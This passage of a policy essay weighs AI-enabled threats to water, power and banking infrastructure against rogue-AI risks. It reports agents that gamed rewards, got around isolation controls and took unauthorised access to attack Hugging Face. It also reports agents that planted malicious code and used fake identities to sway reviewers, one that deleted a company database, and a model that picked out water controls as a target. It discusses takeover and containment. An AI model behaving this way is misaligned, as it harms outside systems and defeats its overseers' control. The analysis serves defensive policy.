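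The financial system as a whole still needs attention, because no bank can secure all the suppliers and shared software it relies on. Government systems are another weak point. In November a cyber incident hit the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026) reports that banking regulators told Congress on 1 December that they were being "vigilant" after the breach of a Treasury system.

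The grid has the largest potential losses of the three, but a $100 billion blackout would require coordinated break-ins at dozens to hundreds of sites. This makes the worst case less likely but doesn't protect individual utilities. *DOE CESER Unveils First Strategy Plan to Strengthen Energy Sector Security* (Jamison, 2026) quotes the then head of the Energy Department's security office as saying that some organisations have one person for IT or OT, "not even a dedicated cyber person". Small utilities like these have more in common with a village waterworks than with a large power company, so size may be a better guide than sector when a government allocates grants.

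Existing institutions don't divide money this way. Each sector has a federal agency that coordinates its security, and Broadband Breakfast reports that 14 of the 16 are severely underfunded. The agencies for education and agriculture have roughly $250,000 a year, enough for one or two specialists.

### How priorities are set in practice

President Trump ordered a national clearinghouse for software flaws on 2 June 2026, and the government launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense run it with companies that volunteer. Anyone can report a flaw through a website called VINCE. According to Executive Gov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), the Gold Eagle software helps check reports and remove duplicates, and reports that meet CISA's standards become cases for coordinated repair. Gold Eagle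 is also supposed to show defenders which flaws to fix first.

The government's AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse addresses a real problem, since thousands of AI-generated reports are useless to an operator that can't tell which ones matter. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, found that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but that the clearinghouse could help organisations prioritise.

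Its success depends largely on companies sharing what they find. FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can't Afford To Botch* (2026) warns that they will hold back if sharing exposes them to lawsuits or antitrust claims. When it launched, the main legal protections for such sharing were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. FDD also warns that the government lacks skilled staff to judge the reports, and that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a valuable target for attackers.

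Cybersecurity Dive describes two industry schemes that, like the government's, coordinate repairs to open-source software. One is the Linux Foundation's Akrites, and the other is Athena, which the security company Chainguard launched with partners including JPMorgan Chase. More schemes could mean more repairs, but maintainers may also receive the same report from all three, each time with a different priority.

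There is little evidence yet of what Gold Eagle has achieved. When the White House (2026) announced it, officials said it was already receiving and ranking flaws at unprecedented speed and scale, but they did not publish how many flaws had been received or patched. Judging the program's effect would also require knowing how many operators had installed the patches, and how quickly.

The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure tries to set priorities across sectors. Nine large companies, including JPMorgan Chase, AT&T and Southern Company, launched it in February 2026. They were worried about their dependence on each other and about the federal government's retreat from its partnerships with industry, according to Utility Dive. Their 18-month plan is to map those dependencies, prepare for several emergencies at once, support government operations against attackers and advise lawmakers.

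*Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*, in Business News This Week, reports that the Alliance had nearly 50 member companies by late November and that chief executives from six more sectors were joining. In new guidance, the Alliance asks companies which services they must protect first, how fast they can act on a serious weakness, whether real tests have proved they can recover, and who is responsible for the remaining risk. These are good questions, and the third is unusually demanding because it requires proof. But the Alliance selects members with the resources to contribute, while the operators with the cheapest improvements left to make are mostly small. It plans to consult small utilities, but consultation alone won't pay for their repairs.

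The Alliance also started without some federal support, because the Trump administration had abolished the council that let companies and officials meet privately without antitrust concerns. In July CISA created a successor called ANCHOR-CI (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*).

Project Armor is closer to direct protection. The Energy Department's security office is running this five-year programme to harden important energy sites through assessments and cyber and physical upgrades, according to MeriTalk (2026). In November, officials were still describing its plans and had not said publicly how many sites it had upgraded or what it would spend. The office has reported that software from a separate research project detected and located cyber threats with 95% accuracy (Executive Gov, *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*).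 That figure alone doesn't show that the tool would be useful. If a utility's network produced 1,000 harmless events a day and the software wrongly flagged 5% of them, staff would have 50 false alarms to investigate every day.

In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Visa, published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. They urged every organisation to fix its "highest-risk weaknesses", governments to fund defence, and leading AI companies to give infrastructure operators funding, training and hands-on help. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* notes that the signatories offered no commitments, deadlines or specific investments. Some were already paying for security work elsewhere. The letter also leaves each organisation to work out which of its weaknesses are the riskiest.

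Axios also mentions an attack on American water systems that used what appeared to be an AI-generated script. Other accounts of the summer's water attacks report no use of AI, and Axios doesn't identify who examined the script.

Evidence for AI-based defence in general is also limited. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* strongly favours it but acknowledges that the best results so far come from controlled tests and pilots, not from widespread use in infrastructure.

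### Patching fast without stopping the service

Patching immediately can break an operator's own service, but testing first leaves the operator exposed for longer. The Alliance expects more interruptions as companies replace old systems and install more fixes. Hurried changes may have contributed to some of the November outages.

The ranking rule can also help an operator decide whether to test a patch before installing it. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing a $500,000 outage, and two weeks of testing would reduce that to 0.2%. Testing prevents $9,000 of expected loss. If an attack through the flaw would cost $5 million, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack in those two weeks is below 0.18%. The chance might well be higher for a machine that anyone can reach from the internet, so the operator should patch it at once. It is probably lower for a controller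 behind several firewalls, so the operator can test that patch first.

Operators also don't have to make the choice for every machine at once. The Alliance recommends trying a change on a small part of the system before installing it everywhere, and using temporary protections while a permanent fix is being prepared. If a company has 100 similar substations, testing a patch at two of them first limits the damage if the patch breaks equipment. Software suppliers should likewise update a few customers first, because a faulty update sent to all of them at once can cause a national outage.

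Operators may soon have more equipment that never gets patched. Leo Simonovich, whose employer Siemens Energy sells security services to operators, writes in POWER that he expects software makers to secure their current products and abandon many older ones. Operators would then have to rely on firewalls and segmentation to protect more of the network, and would need backups in case those defenses fail.

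### The case for recovery

Preparing for recovery helps with more kinds of trouble than any other measure in the example. It helps after an attack through an unknown flaw, a stolen password or a dishonest employee, and after a bad patch or a storm. If the invented utility also had a 5% yearly chance of an accidental failure costing $10 million, recovery would be worth $9 per dollar spent instead of $6, while the value of the other three measures wouldn't change. Past attacks also support preparing for recovery, since staff in Ukraine restored power by hand within hours and staff at the Polish heating plant restored its controllers from backups.

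CI Fortify has two aims, recovery and isolation. Isolation means disconnecting control systems from outside networks while still delivering the service. CISA tells operators to assume that, in a conflict, attackers will already have some access to their OT and that phone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable. It wants them to be able to run safely in isolation "for weeks to months". MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, drew a similar lesson from a December 2024 exercise in which over 200 people from 70 organisations rehearsed a prolonged cyber conflict.

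Operating in isolation for weeks is much harder than doing it for a few hours, as engineers did in Ukraine. Staff would have to work long shifts at sites that are normally unstaffed, and fewer of them know how to run modern equipment by hand. Restoring the computers can also depend on systems outside the plant. The law firm Crowell highlights CISA's warning that some recovery procedures need a licensing server or a connection to the business network, either of which might be unavailable in the same crisis.

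Many organisations seem overconfident about how well they would cope with a cyberattack. Opengear, which sells backup connections to network equipment, surveyed 514 technology and security chiefs and divided them into two groups by how well they could recover remotely. In the better-prepared group, 93% were confident that they could isolate compromised systems and keep access to the rest, but only 15% could get secure access to their equipment right away if the main network failed. Help Net Security's *Most CIOs and CISOs expect to contain attacks* (2026) also reports that about one in six organisations in each group had no formal tests of network resilience. Opengear benefits from this finding and the answers are self-reported, but respondents are more likely to overstate their readiness than understate it.

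Recovery can't replace prevention entirely. Backups don't undo the theft of data, and they are useless if an intruder has erased or corrupted them, so an operator needs copies that nobody can reach from its network. Physical limits and spare parts matter more than recovery drills for equipment such as transformers, which can take months to build. For most other systems, an operator can test its recovery by disconnecting part of the network on a quiet day and timing how long staff take to restore service.

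## Is rogue AI or human misuse the threat to plan for?

Infrastructure operators should plan mainly for people who misuse AI. People have caused almost all the damage so far, and most defences against them would also help against a rogue AI system. AI companies have more reason to plan for rogue AI, because it would probably start on their own computers.

### Who worries about what

Robert Lee runs Dragos, which protects industrial companies and investigates attacks on them. According to Antena 3, he is one of many security specialists who think AI leaders' talk of theoretical catastrophes distracts from the crime and warfare that AI already assists. He thinks operators could defend themselves successfully but doesn't expect them to. Adevărul reports that he agrees with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people will die, but he expects attacks on operational technology (OT) to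 cause the deaths.

Lee fears AI will spread knowledge that few groups have now. Russian military hackers learned a great deal from attacking Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016, and he thinks putting this experience into a model would let them attack on a larger scale. In 2017 hackers linked to Russia targeted the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant. They might have caused a major accident if their malware had not unexpectedly shut the plant down. Dragos' *Frontier AI in OT Defense* describes such abilities spreading even before AI, with states arming non-state groups by 2024. Dragos sells protection against these attackers, so it gains from attention to them.

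Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense, gives a more general reason to worry about human misuse. Cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects, partly because attackers couldn't predict the results and had too few experts. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), he expects AI to ease the shortage of experts most. His argument holds even if AI systems always follow instructions.

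Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University also put misuse ahead of rogue AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. An AI system is misaligned when it acts against the intent of its developer or user. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it.

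Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. In "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a 2024 article in *Science*, they and 23 co-authors warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. They also listed malicious use as a danger.

Amodei made the most specific prediction in an essay published on 12 September 2026. He wrote that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers). He estimated the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. The same essay also warns about people using AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, according to TechRadar's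 *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) had already criticised people who treat AI risks in a "quasi-religious way". He and Lee disagree less than a choice between rogue AI and human misuse suggests.

Some of the most likely dangers involve both human misuse and rogue AI. AISI, quoted by Asianet Newsable, says harm may come from deliberate misuse of public models and from capable agents that exceed their authority inside an AI company. In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, describes a third possibility, in which non-state attackers, who may not have the best model, lose control of their own agents. He thinks the agents would probably hit something poorly protected, such as water or food supplies. Ciaran Martin's worst case is a similar runaway attack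 with an AI component. He thinks it probably wouldn't be fully automated but could still force ambulances to divert and stop shops from taking payments.

The intrusion at the Mexican water utility also had mixed causes. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that a person was using Claude to attack several government organisations when the model independently identified a system connected to the water controls as a potentially critical target. The attempt to reach the controls failed. This was human misuse, but the idea that could have endangered the water supply seems to have come from the model. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, expect most real cases to combine several causes.

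### Does the record point to people?

People carried out NotPetya, the Binance theft and the freezer attacks. AI agents acting without permission have done little damage by comparison. Amodei accepts that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic harm. An operator who planned only from past losses would ignore rogue AI.

The best reply is that the record is too short. Agents capable of such attacks have existed for little more than a year, so the lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence that one won't happen. The long record of human attacks is also weak evidence, because it comes from a time when only humans could attack.

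If the absence of past disasters counts against a rogue AI taking over the internet, it counts even more strongly against a state causing a week-long blackout, since states have had decades to try. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta, discusses why the "cyber Pearl Harbor" predicted since the early 2000s never came. The rogue AI and blackout predictions both depend on AI changing what attackers can do.

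Near misses are more informative than damage totals. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy argues in POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* that operators should treat the recent agent incidents as near misses, because serious attacks happened as side effects of agents pursuing other goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and they took access that nobody had given them. This weakens part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, that a system which misinterprets its instructions would fail in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones, because testing protects outsiders only if the system can't get out of the test.

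Narayanan and Kapoor also expected agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. Yet OpenAI traces the July attack on Hugging Face to agents that had learned to chase rewards in unintended ways, and those agents were quite effective. But OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor say the process should work. The attack shows that misaligned agents can break into a company, but not that they would seize the internet or keep control of it.

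A rogue AI's physical needs might limit it. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* points out that AI needs electricity, cooling, specialised chips and networks, so in most cases people could stop a dangerous system by cutting one of these off. That is a fair argument against the risk of human extinction, but it is less reassuring for hospitals and banks. If the system ran in a data centre that also served them, shutting down the data centre would disrupt their services.

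The possible damage could be large enough to justify planning for something that has never happened. A 3% yearly chance of a $300 billion attack gives an expected loss of $9 billion a year, the same as a 90% yearly chance of another $10 billion attack like NotPetya. But nobody knows whether 3% is close to correct. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation because there are no similar past events from which to estimate the probability, and experts' guesses vary by orders of magnitude. Amodei's forecast covers what a swarm could do but gives no probability that one will do it.

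Grey and Segerie report another argument for giving unlikely disasters extra weight: people can't learn from a mistake that ends civilisation. This matters a great deal for AI policy as a whole, but less when a utility is choosing what to protect, because people can recover from nearly any blackout or banking failure, however expensive.

### Do the two threats compete for money?

Lee's objection would be most serious if work on rogue AI left operators with less to spend on defence. Cases of this are hard to find. The main American grant programme for small operators has no new money, but there is no sign that Congress withheld funds to pay for work on rogue AI.

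AI safety research and infrastructure security are usually funded from different sources. In *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors asked big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A water utility pays for security out of customers' bills, local taxes or grants. An AI company could hire more safety researchers without taking staff from a water utility, although the two might compete for a few security specialists.

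Fear of rogue agents can help make the case for ordinary defences. Simonovich uses the agent incidents to argue for segmentation, faster patching and backups. Asianet Newsable reports that in July Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, began asking more than 40 companies to work together on AI threats to infrastructure. The Hugging Face attack happened that month, but it is unclear whether it prompted him.

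Competition for political effort is more plausible. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that making society more resilient requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate and many organisations to improve their defences, while the president can restrict AI companies with far less help. Restrictions also place the burden on the companies that people blame for the risk. A government alarmed by rogue AI might therefore restrict those companies and neglect the defences of infrastructure such as waterworks.

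They don't show that any government has made this trade. They also say Washington has yet to take concrete action on measures that both camps support, such as transparency rules and audits. If so, the main obstacle is the government's difficulty in passing and carrying out policy, and operators would be short of money even without the debate over rogue AI.

Guarding against rogue AI and guarding against human misuse conflict most clearly over access to strong models. Delaying a model's release gives its developer time to find dangerous behaviour, but defenders also have to wait for the model. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model trained to refuse all hacking tasks can't help defenders find flaws in infrastructure, while determined attackers can train their own models. Giving vetted defenders early access, as Anthropic does, only reduces this conflict.

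### Can anyone deter an AI system?

Fear of retaliation protects infrastructure from attacks by states. Mandiant's founder, Kevin Mandia, told reporters in April that it would probably keep hackers from cutting power in the United States (Sabin, 2026, *Future of Cybersecurity*). Nakasone says states know the risks of attacking America directly. In the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman calls this situation a "cyberattack overhang". He argues that much infrastructure is insecure, and that infrastructure mostly keeps working because capable attackers hold back.

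If a rogue AI gained the abilities of a state, infrastructure could lose the protection it now gets from states' caution about attacking it. An AI system has no territory to attack or bank account to freeze, and it might not respond to threats as a person would. Governments also have no experience of deterring one.

But deterrence matters only if there is a motive to attack. A state at war may want to black out enemy territory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score, and nobody has reported an agent whose goal was to cut off a city's power. Agents could still cause a blackout as a side effect, but the $100 billion blackout GovAI describes would require coordinated attacks on dozens to hundreds of sites, which is unlikely to happen by accident. A self-spreading program would be a more plausible accident.

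Many people are hard to deter as well. Newman's main worry about deterrence is that AI will give non-state groups abilities that only states have now. Suppose ten states can carry out a major attack and each has a 0.2% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year is about 2%. If AI gives the same ability to 50 criminal or activist groups, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one attack from those groups alone is about 40%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that losing the protection of deterrence could be a very large problem even without rogue AI.

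Governments can also deter the companies that build and run AI systems. California is already suing OpenAI over its agents' attacks, and the prospect of damages gives every developer a reason to be careful. In this respect a rogue AI may be easier to deal with than a foreign state, because the responsible company can usually be found and made to pay. Deterrence works less well for open-weight models, because the developer doesn't control the copies and the person running one may be impossible to find.

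The worst consequence of an undeterred AI might be that the wrong party is blamed for its attack. Hugging Face did not know at first who had attacked it. If agents damaged a power grid during a crisis, a government might blame a rival state and retaliate before anyone found the cause. The former officials and security experts Axios interviewed in February tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. Governments would need a quick way to contact AI companies and each other, and the companies would need records good enough to identify their own agents.

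### One mistake in many places

Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 utilities each let an AI agent manage equipment, and each agent has a 0.1% chance a year of making an error that stops the service. On average, one utility a year will lose service. If the errors are independent, most years will have between zero and two outages, and other utilities can lend staff to help. If all the agents share one fault that the same event sets off, most years will have no outages, but about once in 1,000 years all 1,000 utilities will lose service at once.

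Agents can also do damage faster than anyone can intervene. In April, Sabin relayed a report that an AI coding agent had taken nine seconds to delete the main database of PocketOS, a software company, and all the backups stored on the same system. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an agent that controlled almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss.

They answer that too much would then depend on one company, which would be dangerous whether or not its product used AI. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 supports this point, because it crashed computers around the world with no AI agent or attacker involved. The usual precautions apply to agents too. An operator can try an agent at one site first, restrict the commands it can send, and keep a backup the agent can't delete. Regulators could also discourage a whole sector from relying on the same model, though small operators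 may have few alternatives.

People could exploit this weakness on purpose. Jen Easterly, who used to run CISA, told Axios that attackers will feed misleading data to trusted AI systems, which will then cause harm while working as designed. The utility in the example would need the same precautions whether an attacker misled its agent or the agent made the mistake by itself.

How much this risk matters today depends on how many operators let agents control equipment, which is not publicly known. Operators that spend weeks testing an ordinary patch will probably be slow to let an agent run a turbine. The risk will grow as operators become more comfortable with agents, so it would be sensible to limit what agents can do before they are widely used.

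### What the choice changes

Most defenses an operator can buy work against both rogue AI and human misuse, because a controller responds to a command the same way whether a person or an AI system sent it. The table compares the main measures.

| Measure | Against human misuse | Against rogue AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Strong against known flaws | Useful, but weaker against a system that finds new flaws quickly | Slow in OT |
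| Segmentation | Strong | Strong | A capable attacker may find another route |
| Recovery and manual operation | Strong | Strong if backups are out of reach | Doesn't undo theft |
| Physical limits on equipment | Strong | Strong | Covers only the events engineers foresee |
| Narrow permissions for an operator's own agents | Useful if an intruder takes over an agent | Strong | Makes agents less useful |
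| Limits on who can use a model | Useful for some months | Weak | Open-weight models |
| Security and monitoring inside AI companies | Useful against theft and misuse of models | Most important | Doesn't cover copies outside the company |

The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested most of these measures against a rogue AI on a real network. Booz Allen ran the closest test in a laboratory, and Help Net Security reports that AI models often got around segmentation. This is a reason to combine segmentation with recovery, whether the attacker is a rogue AI or a criminal using the same models.

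Adding rogue AI to the plan changes very little for an operator. If rogue AI raised the hypothetical utility's yearly chance of an attack that stops its service from 10% to 11%, and the defences worked equally well against it, the benefit of every measure would rise by 10%. Each dollar spent on taking equipment off the internet would return $22 instead of $20, and each dollar spent on segmentation would return $2.20 instead of $2, so the order of priorities would stay the same.

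People with very different views of AI can support the same defences. Narayanan and Kapoor say that hardening infrastructure against misuse will also protect it from misaligned AI. The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects their view of AI but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is so unlike earlier technology, slowing down defenders while adversaries speed up would be especially dangerous.

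### Who may use the strongest models

Limits on access mainly address misuse. An AI company can check who its customers are, block hacking requests and ban people who break the rules. This stops some attackers and delays others. According to Yeni Şafak, the Frenos study found that the best open-weight model produced workable attack plans far less often than the best commercial models. If that gap reflects a real difference in ability, keeping the best models away from attackers protects water and power companies for now.

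The protection is temporary. Mandia expects criminals, particularly in Russia, to train openly available models for attacks at low cost, and calls this probably inevitable. Saxe expects states to do the same with Chinese open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay concludes that if restrictions can gain only a few months, governments should use the time to strengthen defences. It also warns that a government determined to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would have to restrict open-weight models, perhaps require a licence for each release, and would demand more as the technology improved.

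Even a model that refuses obviously harmful requests often can't tell what a request is for, because it has only the text of the request. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a persuasive email, which could be an advertisement or an attempt to steal a password. They would rather improve email filters, browsers and staff training, because these defenses work however the attacker wrote the message.

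Customer checks do almost nothing about an AI system that goes wrong inside the company that made it, because they apply to outside users. The models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running inside OpenAI with reduced safeguards. Limits on access could still reduce the risk indirectly, since fewer organisations with very capable models means fewer places where someone could lose control of one. But those organisations would become more powerful, and a failure at any of them could do more harm.

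The two views do lead to different policies on open-weight models. If misuse is the main concern, publishing models has some benefits, because schools, hospitals and small software projects can use them for defence without depending on a few companies. If loss of control is the main concern, publication is much harder to justify, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once others have copied it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict and recommend promoting open models cautiously for now, while being ready to change course. That is reasonable for weaker models, but the strongest ones deserve more caution because changing course later won't recover a model that is already public.

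American policy has been moving the other way. Asianet Newsable relays a report that the Trump administration's draft framework for testing advanced AI would exempt American open-weight models from voluntary government tests. The exemption makes little sense whether the threat is rogue AI or human misuse, because testing before publication is especially useful for a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards.

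### Security inside AI companies

An infrastructure operator can't see what an AI company's agents are doing until they reach the operator's network. The AI company can restrict the agents' access, watch their actions and stop them much earlier. After the July attack, these precautions look like the most useful way to spend money on protection against rogue AI.

Many of them are ordinary security work. Saxe says the industry knew such an incident could happen but had not taken the basic measures to prevent it. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* takes a similar view and argues that inflated claims can obscure how AI is changing the threat. OpenAI's history fits this reading, since an alert in June led staff to the test that was causing trouble and they let it continue. Better management could have prevented much of the harm without any advance in AI alignment.

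The agents' behaviour was still important. OpenAI says its models got around controls it had designed to isolate them. As models improve, containing them will require better controls. A company that relies on containment alone has no protection when containment fails, so it also needs models that are less prone to attacking other people's computers.

Amodei proposes putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has promised to do the same. Ten evaluators at each of ten companies, at $300,000 a year apiece, would cost $30 million a year, a tenth of what the proposed Senate bill would spend annually on drinking water security. A rich country could easily afford both. It would be harder to ensure that evaluators can see enough to notice trouble, and that someone with authority will stop a profitable project when they find it.

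An AI company that protects its models from theft and closely monitors its agents helps infrastructure operators with both rogue AI and human misuse. A state or criminal group that stole the company's strongest model could run it without safeguards.

### Would patching stop an AI takeover?

Some people who fear an AI takeover want AI companies to use their best models to fix nearly every flaw in important open-source software, so that a rogue system would have fewer ways to spread. The plan would probably help, but less than its supporters hope, even if someone paid the roughly $2 billion it might cost.

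The first obstacle to patching software with AI would be the shortage of maintainers. AI can write patches quickly, but people still have to review them, and attackers with slightly older models could submit harmful changes disguised as improvements. Asianet Newsable reports that agents in AISI's evaluation tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to influence a human reviewer. Maintainers would have to scrutinize submissions more closely at the same time as they had the most patches to approve.

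The patches might also be written by the kind of system they are supposed to guard against. A company that isn't sure its newest model is trustworthy can't let it repair the world's software without checks. The company could have an older model review the changes, or accept only patches that pass independent tests, but that would make the project slower and more expensive.

Attackers can exploit hardware and people as well as software. Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that researchers disclosed in 2018, affected most of the world's computers. Security researchers have scrutinized the graphics chips that run AI models less than ordinary processors, so these chips may contain more flaws of this kind. Patches can't stop attackers from tricking employees. A rogue AI inside an AI company may already have access to valuable systems without exploiting anything.

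Fixing most flaws also protects less against a stronger attacker. Suppose a target has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in. The next table shows the chance that an attacker finds at least one, assuming each discovery is independent.

| Attacker | Chance of finding each flaw | 100 flaws left | 10 flaws left | 1 flaw left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 0.5% | 39% | 5% | 0.5% |
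| Very capable AI system | 20% | Almost 100% | 89% | 20% |

Removing 90 of the 100 flaws cuts the criminals' chance of getting in by nearly nine-tenths, but it cuts the AI system's chance by only about a tenth. The project would have to be almost complete before it offered much protection against the AI system. It might also have to finish within a year, before open-weight models caught up, in which case it couldn't wait for AI to become cheaper.

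Mass patching is therefore easier to justify as a defense against today's criminals than against an AI takeover. People who care mainly about takeover should still want the most widely used software fixed, because a flaw there could let a rogue system into millions of machines at once. After that, additional money would probably do more good inside AI companies, where staff may be able to stop a dangerous system before it reaches anyone else's software.
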